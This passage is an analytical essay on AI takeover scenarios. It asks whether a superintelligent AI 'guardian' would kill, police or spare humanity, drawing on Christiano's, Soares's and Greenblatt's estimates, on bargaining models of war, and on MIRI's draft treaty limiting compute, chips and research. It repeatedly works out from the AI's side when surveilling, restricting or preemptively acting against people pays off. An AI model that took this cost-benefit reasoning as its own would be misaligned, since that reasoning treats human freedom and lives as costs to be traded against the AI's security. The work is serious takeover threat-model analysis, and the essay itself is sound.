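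10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² + 10⁻¹² = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹

This is about 1/900 of the loss from leaving people unpoliced, and about 1/40 of the sunlight figure. A loss of 1 per cent is probably too high for what Christiano calls an inconvenience. Even if the harm took away the guardian's entire future, the total would rise only to about 10⁻⁹, roughly twice the sunlight figure.

Christiano gives no derivation for his numbers, but another participant in the discussion offers part of one. The participant argues that a guardian could keep several superintelligent police for every human without using much energy compared with the human's own body, let alone compared with a trillionth of the guardian's resources. The police would be more copies of the AIs and robots the guardian already had everywhere else, and they could also do other jobs, such as looking after the place where people live and controlling its machinery.

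The energy claim is easy to check. Suppose each person has ten police, each running on 100 watts, as a human body does. Policing eight billion people would then take 8 trillion watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so this is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its output, a fiftieth of Christiano's trillionth.

Today's AI hardware needs much more than 100 watts to do much less. But another participant in the discussion points out that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on roughly 20 watts, so physics allows a good deal of intelligence on very little power. A trillionth of the Sun's output would also provide nearly 48 kilowatts per person for policing, which leaves plenty of room for inefficiency.

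The energy figures don't show whether the police would bring the risk below one in a billion. To do that, the police would have to catch every serious project, including those that clever people had worked hard to hide. With several superintelligent observers for each person, that seems achievable. The police themselves might be the weaker point, because a shared flaw could disable them all at once. But the guardian would use the same kind of machine for everything else, so such a flaw would endanger it even if there were no humans.

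### Watching people or killing them

Soares seems to disagree with all of this, since he expects disassembling people to be much easier than monitoring them well enough. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*.

Yet the two claims are compatible, because Soares compares the resources needed for monitoring people with those needed for killing them, while Christiano compares them with everything the guardian owns. Monitoring could take a thousand times more resources than killing and still use less than a trillionth of what the guardian has. Soares's comparison matters for the AI he is writing about, which is completely indifferent to people and would kill everyone if that took even slightly fewer resources than monitoring them.

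A guardian with some wish to keep people alive has to weigh that wish against what it would save by killing them. On Christiano's figures, killing everyone would save it at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ of its future. If it valued human survival at a billionth of that future, survival would be worth about ninety times the saving. Killing also brings risks, because a failed attempt would turn people who might have cooperated into enemies. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt adds that an AI that kills fewer people may find it easier to keep human allies through a transitional period.

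Because policing people would take few resources, a strong guardian that cares about them at least a little would have no security reason to kill them. It is less clear how restricted their lives would be. In the same discussion, Soares mentions a future he considers improbable, in which humanity survives but can never leave the solar system or rise above a low level of technology. The participant who proposed the police replies that a guardian could avoid both restrictions with little effort, and expects people to get a small share of resources, which need not come with either restriction. Police would presumably accompany any people who left the solar system.

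### What unpoliced self-rule would have to be worth

Policing of this kind keeps people alive by controlling what they do. The formula counts the guardian's losses and expenses but leaves out whatever people lose, so a guardian that cares about self-rule needs another term. Let h be the value it places on the self-rule that policing would take away, again as a share of its future. In the example, it would forgo policing only if

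h > 10⁻⁸ − 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 10⁻⁸

The guardian would spare the Earth's sunlight if it valued people at about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its future or more. To leave them unpoliced, it would have to value their self-rule about 22 times as highly. A guardian willing to give up a billionth of its future for humanity falls between these thresholds, so it would spare the sunlight but police people.

Christiano's argument is therefore only partly reassuring for anyone who hopes that people will go on governing themselves. As policing becomes more effective and takes fewer resources, people are safer from being killed as a precaution, but a guardian gives up more by leaving them unwatched. A guardian that cared only about security might go well beyond his limits. If a second trillionth of its resources cut the risk another thousandfold, the expected loss would fall from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁴, saving about ten times the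 resources used. It would keep adding precautions until the next one took more resources than it saved.

A guardian could also choose something between full policing and none. The next table adds an invented middle option, which might mean watching the largest computers and little else. The loss is 1 per cent throughout.

| Policy | Chance of harm | Spending | Security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policing | One in a million | None | 10⁻⁸ |
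| Light policing | One in 100 million | 10⁻¹³ | About 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Full policing, at Christiano's limits | One in a billion | 10⁻¹² | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Light policing achieves about 99 per cent of the possible reduction in expected loss. Full policing reduces the loss by only another 9 × 10⁻¹¹ of the guardian's future, so a guardian that valued the remaining freedoms at a ten-billionth of its future would stop at light policing. It would have to value humans more than that to leave them the sunlight. If real risks follow this pattern, even a faint preference for self-rule could protect people from the most intrusive control, though not from all control. The pattern may not hold if a dangerous project could run on a few hidden machines. Watching the large machines would then achieve little, and the guardian would have to choose between close surveillance and a substantial risk.

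### Weak and contested guardians

Christiano's numbers depend on the guardian having vast resources. He puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and an AI that controlled an economy the size of ours could not police eight billion people on that. Ten police per person, each using 100 watts, would need 8 trillion watts, about two-fifths of the roughly 20 trillion watts that humanity uses today. That force would take less than a trillionth of the guardian's energy only once the guardian had captured about 2 per cent of the Sun's output.

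A young guardian with no competitors might still police people. Diverting energy to policing would slow its growth, but Greenblatt's estimates suggest that a delay of under a year would lose it about a billionth of its future or less. In the example, leaving people unpoliced would lose it about ten times as much.

If a guardian is at war with an equal, though, a few days' delay could decide who gets most of the universe. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano calls conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He also expects trouble from weak AIs, which might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats. He thinks a takeover is about 50 per cent likely to kill billions. An AI could also kill people for their resources because it does not care about them at all, but he thinks this is less likely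 than either kind of conflict.

Soares replies that he does not expect long fights over resources. He suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If he is right that it is fairly easy, the most dangerous period could be short, and policing would soon require as few resources as Christiano describes. Another participant suggests that the first AI to try to exterminate humanity may be unable to do it. A later, stronger AI would then have more to fear from people, because they would remember the attempt and be warier and better prepared.

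In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs, meaning ones that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, took over. He guesses that about half of the people now living would die on average, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people on average |
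| Taking and keeping power, if industry has not already caused extinction | 5% | About 25% of people on average |
| A wish to kill people or to change them drastically | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people on average |

The middle category is closest to the security cost. It combines deaths during the takeover with later killings by an AI whose hold on power is still incomplete, and Greenblatt does not estimate the two separately. He says the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody, and that weaker AIs would probably kill more because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Having many rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one stood to gain from mass death, for instance in a pandemic.

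His unusually broad definition of death includes changing someone into an extremely different person without their informed consent. One of his examples is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. A guardian could use the same method to make people harmless, so some of the deaths in his estimate might be of people who are still healthy and contented but have lost any wish to govern themselves.

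These are rough guesses, and Greenblatt has changed them considerably. In an earlier discussion under Soares's post, he gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. He later cut the first figure to perhaps 20 per cent. He also initially thought a war between AIs and humans was unlikely to kill so many, but later decided this was unclear. The estimates are better evidence of where he sees the danger than of its size. Like Christiano, he expects more killing when AIs are weak or insecure, which is also when it would be hardest to spare resources for policing.

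### Aversion to small risks

Under the formula, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything is as bad as a guaranteed loss of a billionth of it. But a guardian might weigh possible losses more heavily than guaranteed ones, just as people often pay more for insurance than the average loss it covers. On Christiano's figures, multiplying every expected loss by about 45 would make the security cost of policed humans equal the sunlight figure.

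The same multiplier would raise the security cost of leaving humans unpoliced to about a thousand times the sunlight figure. A moderately cautious guardian would therefore police people more closely well before it had any reason to get rid of them. Only a guardian that refused every avoidable risk, however small, would be sure to find policing inadequate. Such a guardian would be hard to live with and would struggle to achieve anything, because every probe it launched and every copy it made of itself would also carry some tiny risk.

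A guardian's caution could also protect people. The participant who proposed the police objects that Soares's argument leaves out an AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. If a guardian thinks it may meet aliens who dislike the killing of weaker species, exterminating humanity is a risk. The guardian would have less reason to preserve human self-rule, since the aliens might not object to a well-run police force.

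### Errors in estimating tiny probabilities

No guardian could learn from experience that its chance of trouble was one in a billion, because it would have to observe billions of similar cases. The number would have to come from a model of how humans and machines behave, and the model could be wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that the guardian sees a one-in-10,000 chance that its model is badly mistaken, and that the true risk in that case is one in a thousand. The possibility of error then adds 10⁻⁷ to the chance of harm, a hundred times the risk the model predicts. With a 1 per cent loss, the security cost of policed humans is about 10⁻⁹, a little over twice the sunlight figure.

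This is a serious problem for anyone who takes Christiano's billionth at face value. The figure is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and few arguments about minds and technologies that don't exist yet deserve 99.99 per cent confidence. But the corrected figure is still only a tenth of the loss from leaving people unpoliced in the first example. That estimate would also need correcting, probably by more, because it depends on predicting what free people will invent. So doubt about the numbers gives a guardian a stronger reason to police people than to kill them.

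A guardian could reduce the doubt by testing its precautions. It might have copies of itself play human conspirators and see how many get past the police. But an agent that looks hard for threats will also find some that are not real. If it restricts people whenever it cannot rule out a danger, the restrictions will accumulate, and most of them may prevent nothing. Under the formula, the guardian has no reason to avoid this unless it counts the lost freedom as a harm.

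### A guardian that values self-rule

Christiano thinks that arguments about resources miss the main issue. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says that keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for or against their survival would matter more. Much the same could apply to self-rule. Even if the difference in risk were negligible, a guardian's slight fondness for independent communities might keep policing light, or a slight dislike of disorder might make it heavy.

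Another participant in that discussion expects AIs trained on human culture to acquire a different motive, respect for the boundaries of any being that matters morally. An AI with this motive would not particularly want humans to exist, but since they already did, it would try not to violate their boundaries. It might regard interference as a wrong to avoid rather than a drawback to weigh against others. It would then have reason to protect its own machines first, and to restrict people only where that was not enough.

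The participant adds, however, that such an AI might leave humanity only a virtual world in a tiny corner of existence, with no prospect of growing. People there could write whatever laws they liked, but they would have no influence over anything outside. The guardian would hardly need to police them, provided that nothing they did could reach the hardware their world ran on. This arrangement would appeal to a guardian worried about security, and it shows that an AI could respect humanity's boundaries even if those boundaries were very narrow.

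A benevolent guardian could easily meet the threshold of 10⁻⁸. Suppose it valued human self-rule at a thousandth of its future, the level at which Greenblatt starts to count an AI's motivation to keep people alive as large. It would also have more to lose, because a rival AI might kill the people in its care. If their lives and welfare made up a tenth of everything it wanted, a one-in-a-million chance of losing them would be an expected loss of 10⁻⁷. That is ten times the expected loss in the first example but only a ten-thousandth of the value it placed on self-rule, so it would let people govern themselves.

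On these invented numbers, policing would become worthwhile only when the chance of disaster reached about 1 per cent. The risk could easily be that high soon after the guardian was built, when other developers might be months from a superintelligence of their own. Even a guardian that cared a great deal about self-rule might then police people closely for the first few years, and would have good reason to stop once the danger had passed. To avoid policing people during those years, it would need some other assurance that they would not build a rival.

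## Why a human promise not to interfere may not be enough

The simplest assurance would be a promise. People could agree never to build a rival AI, the guardian could agree to leave them alone, and neither side would need to spend anything on police or hiding places. Governments have a similar problem. They often fail to make deals that could avoid a war, and political scientists have studied this for decades.

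### Why a deal usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. In his example, two sides are dividing $100. If they go to war instead, it costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

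Suppose that side A would win a war against side B with probability p, and that fighting would cost A c₁ and B c₂, measured as shares of the stake. Both then prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c₁ and p + c₂. This range is as wide as the combined cost of fighting. This *bargaining model of war* assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the stake can be divided. The second assumption holds for galaxies but not for permission to build a superintelligence.

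Fearon finds two main reasons why rational opponents might still fail to reach the deal. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by misrepresenting them. If both are certain of victory, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. Talking may not resolve the disagreement. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of its strength just by announcing it, and revealing its plan would have made winning harder. People under a guardian would more likely want to seem weaker than they were, so the guardian could not just take their word that they had no hidden laboratory.

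The second reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them will later have the reason and the power to break it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings often make cooperation worthwhile, but not here, because a gunslinger who has been shot in the back cannot retaliate.

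The gunslinger analogy is imperfect because a guardian would also be a sheriff. It could punish any breach that left its power intact, so it could accept a promise not to blockade a mine even if people sometimes broke it. A promise not to build a rival AI is much harder to rely on, because a successful breach might leave the guardian unable to punish anyone.

### What happens when the weaker side is gaining

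Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when a shift in power makes agreement impossible. Two sides share a stream of benefits, and either can fight for all of it, which destroys a fraction d. The weaker side would win with probability p today, but its chance will soon rise by Δ. If the stronger side fights now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it waits, it will have to concede whatever its opponent could then win by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d), and will keep only the rest. When both sides care mainly about the long run, fighting now is better for the stronger one if

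Δ(1 − d) > d

In words, peace breaks down when the coming shift in power is worth more than the destruction that peace would avoid.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that humans have a 1 per cent chance of prevailing against a guardian today. If it leaves them free, the chance will rise to 20 per cent. Restricting them now costs 5 per cent of the stake, and this takes the place of war in the formula. The guardian can expect to keep

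- 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94 of the stake if it acts now
- 1 − (0.20 × 0.95) = 0.81 of the stake if it waits

The shift is worth 0.19 × 0.95, or about 0.18, which is well above 0.05, so the guardian does better by acting now. If the 0.05 and 0.95 stay the same, any rise in the human chance of more than about 5.3 percentage points would make it act.

If the guardian restricts people now, they can expect about 1 per cent of the stake and the guardian 94 per cent, with the other 5 per cent wasted. Both sides would be better off with a permanent agreement that gave people 3 per cent. But once people had grown stronger, they could expect 19 per cent by fighting and might no longer accept 3. The guardian can foresee this, so it has no reason to make the agreement unless the promise is self-enforcing, meaning that people would still prefer to keep it once they were able to break it.

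Neither side has to be malicious or mistaken. Fearon stresses that they can fail to agree even when they understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining side acts because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

Sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that itself provides military strength. If each small concession changes the odds only slightly, the states keep adjusting the border and never fight. But if one concession includes a mountain pass that transforms the odds, they may go to war over it. In one version of the model, war requires a jump in the odds of at least d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys 5 per cent, that is again about 5.3 percentage points. A guardian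 could renegotiate as ordinary human economic growth gradually shifted the odds, but a secret project that ends with a working superintelligence is more like the mountain pass.

The historical evidence for this kind of reasoning is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. He notes that German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but he doubts that this fear caused the war by itself and thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one. In a later paper, *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon explains the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely by their belief that no deal with Hitler would hold. He also points out that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is hard to explain if commitment problems are what made them long. Enemies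 can sometimes reach agreement despite such problems, although the problems make it harder.

### Goldstein's argument in reverse

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have their own goals and roughly as much power as humanity. He thinks there is a significant chance of war, for three reasons.

Information failures are likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody can reliably read a system's plans from its inner workings. Humans and AIs have also never fought a war that either side could learn from. And people may be overconfident if they think of AIs as tools that could never bargain or fight.

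Power shifts are likely because AI systems improve as developers give them more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up progress by improving one another. Humans could then see that any bargain made today would soon be out of date.

Goldstein's remaining worry is about *focal points*, a concept he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. These are obvious stopping places, such as a river or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, that help enemies limit a war without negotiating. They tend to work when both sides have something similar to lose. An army may spare enemy cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own, but AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return.

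He proposes several remedies, including better tests of what AI systems can do and a physical territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica. To guard against power shifts, he recommends that humans cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit the use of AI to improve AI.

The argument for a cap applies to humans as well as AIs, so a guardian that feared human growth could use it to justify limits on what people build or learn. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over whether AIs may improve themselves, because allowing a limited improvement also allows a limited shift in power. A guardian could make the same argument about a human right to do AI research.

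People might accept such limits voluntarily. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away or restrict the sources of its strength, because doing so may save it from attack. A community that surrendered its largest computers would be easier to believe than one that only promised not to misuse them. But it would have gained its safety by limiting its capabilities, and that limit could be hard to reverse.

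The reversed argument is weaker in one respect, because it requires humans to be gaining on the guardian. They might be if another developer were close to finishing a superintelligence, or if intelligence had a low upper limit. Otherwise the guardian's lead would probably grow, giving humans a reason to attack before their chances got worse. Goldstein points out that a rising power, in this case the guardian, may foresee such an attack and strike first. A young guardian might therefore restrict people either to stop them from catching up or to prevent them from attacking as they fell behind.

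Goldstein also says that strategic models of conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap in power widens. In the bargaining model, the range of possible deals is only as wide as the losses from fighting, so it almost disappears when those losses are close to zero. If a mature guardian could police everyone with a trillionth of its resources, as Christiano thinks, a perfectly reliable human promise would save it little more than that trillionth. Powell's inequality would still show whether restricting people was worthwhile, but they would have almost nothing to bargain with.

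The model therefore best describes a young guardian, which could lose a serious fight and would benefit most from a deal. But the balance of power could also change fastest while the guardian is young, so a human promise would be hardest to trust during that period.

### Why humanity is hard to bind

All of this treats humanity as one party that can make a promise and keep it. Salib and Goldstein make the same simplification in their law-review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), and acknowledge that there are really many humans. They think treating AIs as one party may be less of a simplification, because millions of copies with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker if they could coordinate.

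A few people could also break the promise for their own benefit and put everyone else at risk. Salib and Goldstein observe that when a company shuts down a disobedient AI, the company gets the benefit, but the risk of retaliation falls on everyone the AI expects to side with the company, possibly all of humanity. A group that secretly built a rival to the guardian would be in a similar position. Its members might hope to become rulers or liberators, but if they failed, billions of people who knew nothing about the project could lose their freedom.

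The people who make a promise also cannot bind those who come after them. Powell mentions "the inability of one Congress to bind another" as one reason political bargains fail. An agreement with a guardian might have to last thousands of years, and nearly everyone it covered would be born after it was signed. Powell also shows that leaders may choose a war that harms their country if it improves their own chances of staying in power. A politician who won votes by defying the guardian could endanger the agreement even if most voters wanted to keep it.

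For most treaties, a few violations matter little. But a single group might be enough to release a rival AI. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 groups are able to attempt it, and that each is 99.99 per cent likely to keep the promise in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them keep it for a year is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

So each year there is nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one breach, and over 50 years the chance is more than 99 per cent. Most attempts might fail, and groups might behave better than these figures assume if they could see others being caught. But even if 999 groups are sincere, the last one could still break its promise. The guardian would be safer if it reduced the number of groups able to attempt a breach than if it persuaded almost all of them to promise.

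A human government could police its own citizens. This would preserve more self-rule than policing by the guardian, because people could at least vote on how the system worked. But the government would still need to search for hidden projects, and the guardian would have to trust the searchers.

### Giving people something to lose

Punishment is the most obvious way to enforce a promise, but it deters only people who expect to be better off if they keep their word. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties will not deter a misaligned AI whose owners already intend to shut it down, because it has nothing left to lose. People who expected a guardian to take away their freedom whatever they did would be just as hard to deter. A guardian relying on threats would therefore have to leave people with a life they valued, including some of the self-rule that made them dangerous.

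Salib and Goldstein ask whether legal rights for AIs could produce a stable peace. They start with a situation where AIs have no rights and give each outcome an invented value.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack would not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

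Basic protections, such as an AI's right not to be deleted, do only a little better. In one version, humans exploit the AIs and get 3,500, while the AIs obey and get 1,500, which they prefer to the 1,000 they would get from a war. But this peace depends on how much an attack is worth. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no protection can work, because humans cannot give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone. The AIs will also doubt that humans mean to honour the rights for long, since every improvement for the AIs leaves humans with less.

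A guardian's guarantee of human self-rule could fail for the same reason. If every freedom it granted added to its security cost, people could reasonably wonder how long the guarantee would last. Those who expected the guardian to withdraw it might start preparing a rival, which would give the guardian a reason to end the guarantee.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A single trade is small enough for a court to enforce, and it leaves both sides better off. Over many years, they argue, the gains from trade can far exceed the gains from a victory that would end that trade. In the table, trade would have to raise the value of peace by at least 2,000 for each side before neither could gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Even then, a side that expected to be attacked would do better by attacking too, so the two sides would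 need some trust from the start.

This remedy also works best before the guardian becomes very powerful. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, and accept that a much stronger AI may need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. They expect comparative advantage to keep human labour valuable for longer than many people think, but Yudkowsky's reply about the horses applies here too.

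Still, humans are the ones making the promise, so their gains from trade matter more than the guardian's. A rich guardian could trade at a loss, or share some of what it produced, to give most people a reason to honour the agreement and report anyone who broke it. But this might have little effect on a small group that hated the guardian's rule or expected to do better under a rival.

Letting the guardian verify that people are keeping their word would help with private information, but less with the commitment problem. Fearon describes a deal that Russia might have offered before 1914, promising not to push so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Even if Austria could have watched every Russian move, it would have had to accept a more aggressive policy once Russia was strong enough. A guardian would likewise need to discover a rival AI while it could still stop the project.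 If it could do that reliably, it would be depending on its inspectors and its power to intervene, and the promise would add little.

Keeping watch indefinitely also takes resources. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some kind of dictatorship. In Powell's model, a state may prefer to fight once if staying ready permanently would cost it more than a war. A young guardian that had to devote many resources to inspections might similarly prefer to take away the computers and chip factories that a rival would need, which would leave it with much less to inspect.

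## How monitoring and capability limits would grow

Suppose a guardian begins with one rule, that humans may not build a superintelligence, and leaves people free in everything else. To enforce the rule, it has to notice a project before it succeeds, so it must watch or restrict the things a project would need. Those needs change as people learn more, so the enforcement has to change too, and taking away computers and chip factories might only be the start.

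The best evidence of how far monitoring and capability limits might go comes from plans for humanity to enforce the same rule on itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), is the most detailed. It drafts a fifteen-article treaty that the United States and China would lead, and acknowledges that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. The treaty is written for states that distrust one another, whereas a guardian would see far more than human inspectors and wouldn't need anyone's signature. The draft is therefore better evidence of what an enforcer has to control than of how burdensome the control would be.

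### Large data centres

Scher and colleagues define a superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The rule can't be applied directly, because no one can reliably predict what a new system will be able to do before training it. They therefore count the arithmetic operations used in training.

| Type of training | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
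| Up to 10²² operations | Free of approval and monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and officials can pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

The upper limit is low. For comparison, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit is cautious because nobody knows where the danger starts, and setting it too high might be an irreversible mistake. Existing models have a separate limit because states can't recall the copies that people have downloaded, but might be able to stop people from improving them much.

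Anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence, whatever the model is for. The ban on superintelligence has therefore already expanded to cover a fairly ordinary industrial activity.

Other proposals use similar thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes two plans that would reserve large training runs for a joint international laboratory, one above 10²³ operations and the other above 10²⁴. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

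A cap on operations achieves little unless someone can find the machines. Under MIRI's draft, any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group with undeclared chips could therefore break the lower limit quite easily but would struggle to reach the upper one.

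States would have 120 days to find all these clusters and bring them under supervision. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. The search would have to draw on sales records, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. Because an aluminium smelter draws about as much power as a large data centre, inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that none is a disguised data centre.

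A guardian could probably do all this faster and with less disturbance, but it would still have to know what goes on inside the smelters.

### Chip factories and home computers

The draft also covers chip production, because finding today's chips would be little use if factories kept making new ones in secret. Officials would track each AI chip from the factory to its final location. Factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until someone certified its destruction. The two lead countries could also cap the number of chips the world makes each year, so that no state could stockpile them, leave the treaty and race to a superintelligence before others could react.

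The authors think this is feasible because advanced chip production depends on so few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print them.

Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. They could use cameras and power meters, or rerun a sample of the work to see whether the owner had described it honestly. If they couldn't verify a chip's use, the owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors could fairly easily tell training a new model from running an existing one, because training needs much faster connections between chips. They would find it much harder to tell whether a permitted model was helping people with forbidden research.

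In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this didn't yet matter much, because existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of a superintelligence. That judgement now looks outdated, because by late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading developers' code and doing a growing share of their research. Scher and colleagues say that once models are that capable, governments have to control how people use them as well as how they train them, and that this would be more invasive. An enforcer would need to know what people were asking their AI tools to do.

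Dangerous abilities also need less compute each year. If the compute needed for a given ability drops threefold a year, which is at the low end of most current estimates, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them equal roughly 50 to 160 home computers. At that rate, one home computer could do the work of those 16 H100s after about four years, or after about two if the compute needed fell tenfold a year.

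That arithmetic ignores memory and other practical obstacles, but Scher and colleagues expect the same result if research continues. They doubt that anyone could monitor the world's consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. To avoid such monitoring, they propose restricting the research that makes small computers dangerous.

### Research and researchers

The research restrictions cover new training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much less demanding of compute. They also cover ways to spread training over many small sites, better AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about restricting research, but cannot see how the treaty would hold without it. A single invention can make a limit on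 hardware ineffective almost without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of normal progress.

States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. The ban might spread beyond today's methods, because the proposal allows for restrictions on brain-inspired AI and connectomics (the mapping of connections in the brain) if either looked likely to produce a superintelligence.

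Enforcement then moves from machines to people. Officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. How many people they would have to watch depends on how rare the necessary skills are:

- about 5,000 people do technical work at the leading AI companies
- about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences
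- around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies
- millions or tens of millions know at least the technical basics of AI

A few governments could manage to watch 5,000 people. But better tools let less skilled people do the same work, so an enforcer would have to watch more people. Scher and colleagues concede that a project built on a new approach might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. To counter such projects, they would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at 24 hours' notice, during which officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

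Some of this has happened before in a democracy. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone with no connection to the government. Most people never noticed this law, but they would be more likely to notice restrictions on AI, because far more of them use AI and know how to modify it.

The draft also contains several restraints. Each state would face at most 20 short-notice inspections a year, owners of a few loose chips would not have to register them, and military data centres could negotiate gentler checks. States would not sign without these concessions. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both lead countries approved it. A guardian would have no council above it and no reluctant states to persuade,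 so any restraints would have to come from its own preferences.

A guardian would also disagree with Scher and colleagues about when to lift the restrictions. They want to do so, perhaps after decades, once researchers have shown that they can build a superintelligence that does what people want. The guardian might see that moment as the most dangerous of all, because a superintelligence under firm human control could still be its rival.

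The paper acknowledges that governments could abuse the power to monitor training and track researchers, but argues that an unregulated race is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This answer to the charge of authoritarianism doesn't apply under a guardian either, because power of that kind would already be in one place.

### Watching everyone

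If a dangerous project needed only a home computer and a published idea, an enforcer would have to watch almost everybody. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the most extreme case. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

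Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have begun by closing physics departments. That would probably have failed, because the physicists shut out would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out and told others. Governments might then have confiscated glass and batteries, but plenty would have stayed hidden. Enforcing this would have required informers, raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom considers this the optimistic scenario, since the alternative is that society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb.

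Nick Bostrom doesn't think punishment would solve the problem, because a small group he calls the "apocalyptic residual" would cause destruction even if they would suffer severely for it. If one person in a million belonged to this group, it would have about 8,000 members today, far too many if each could destroy a city. Restricting materials works only when they are scarce. For technologies that make mass destruction easy, he concludes that states would need *preventive policing*, the ability to intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an attack.

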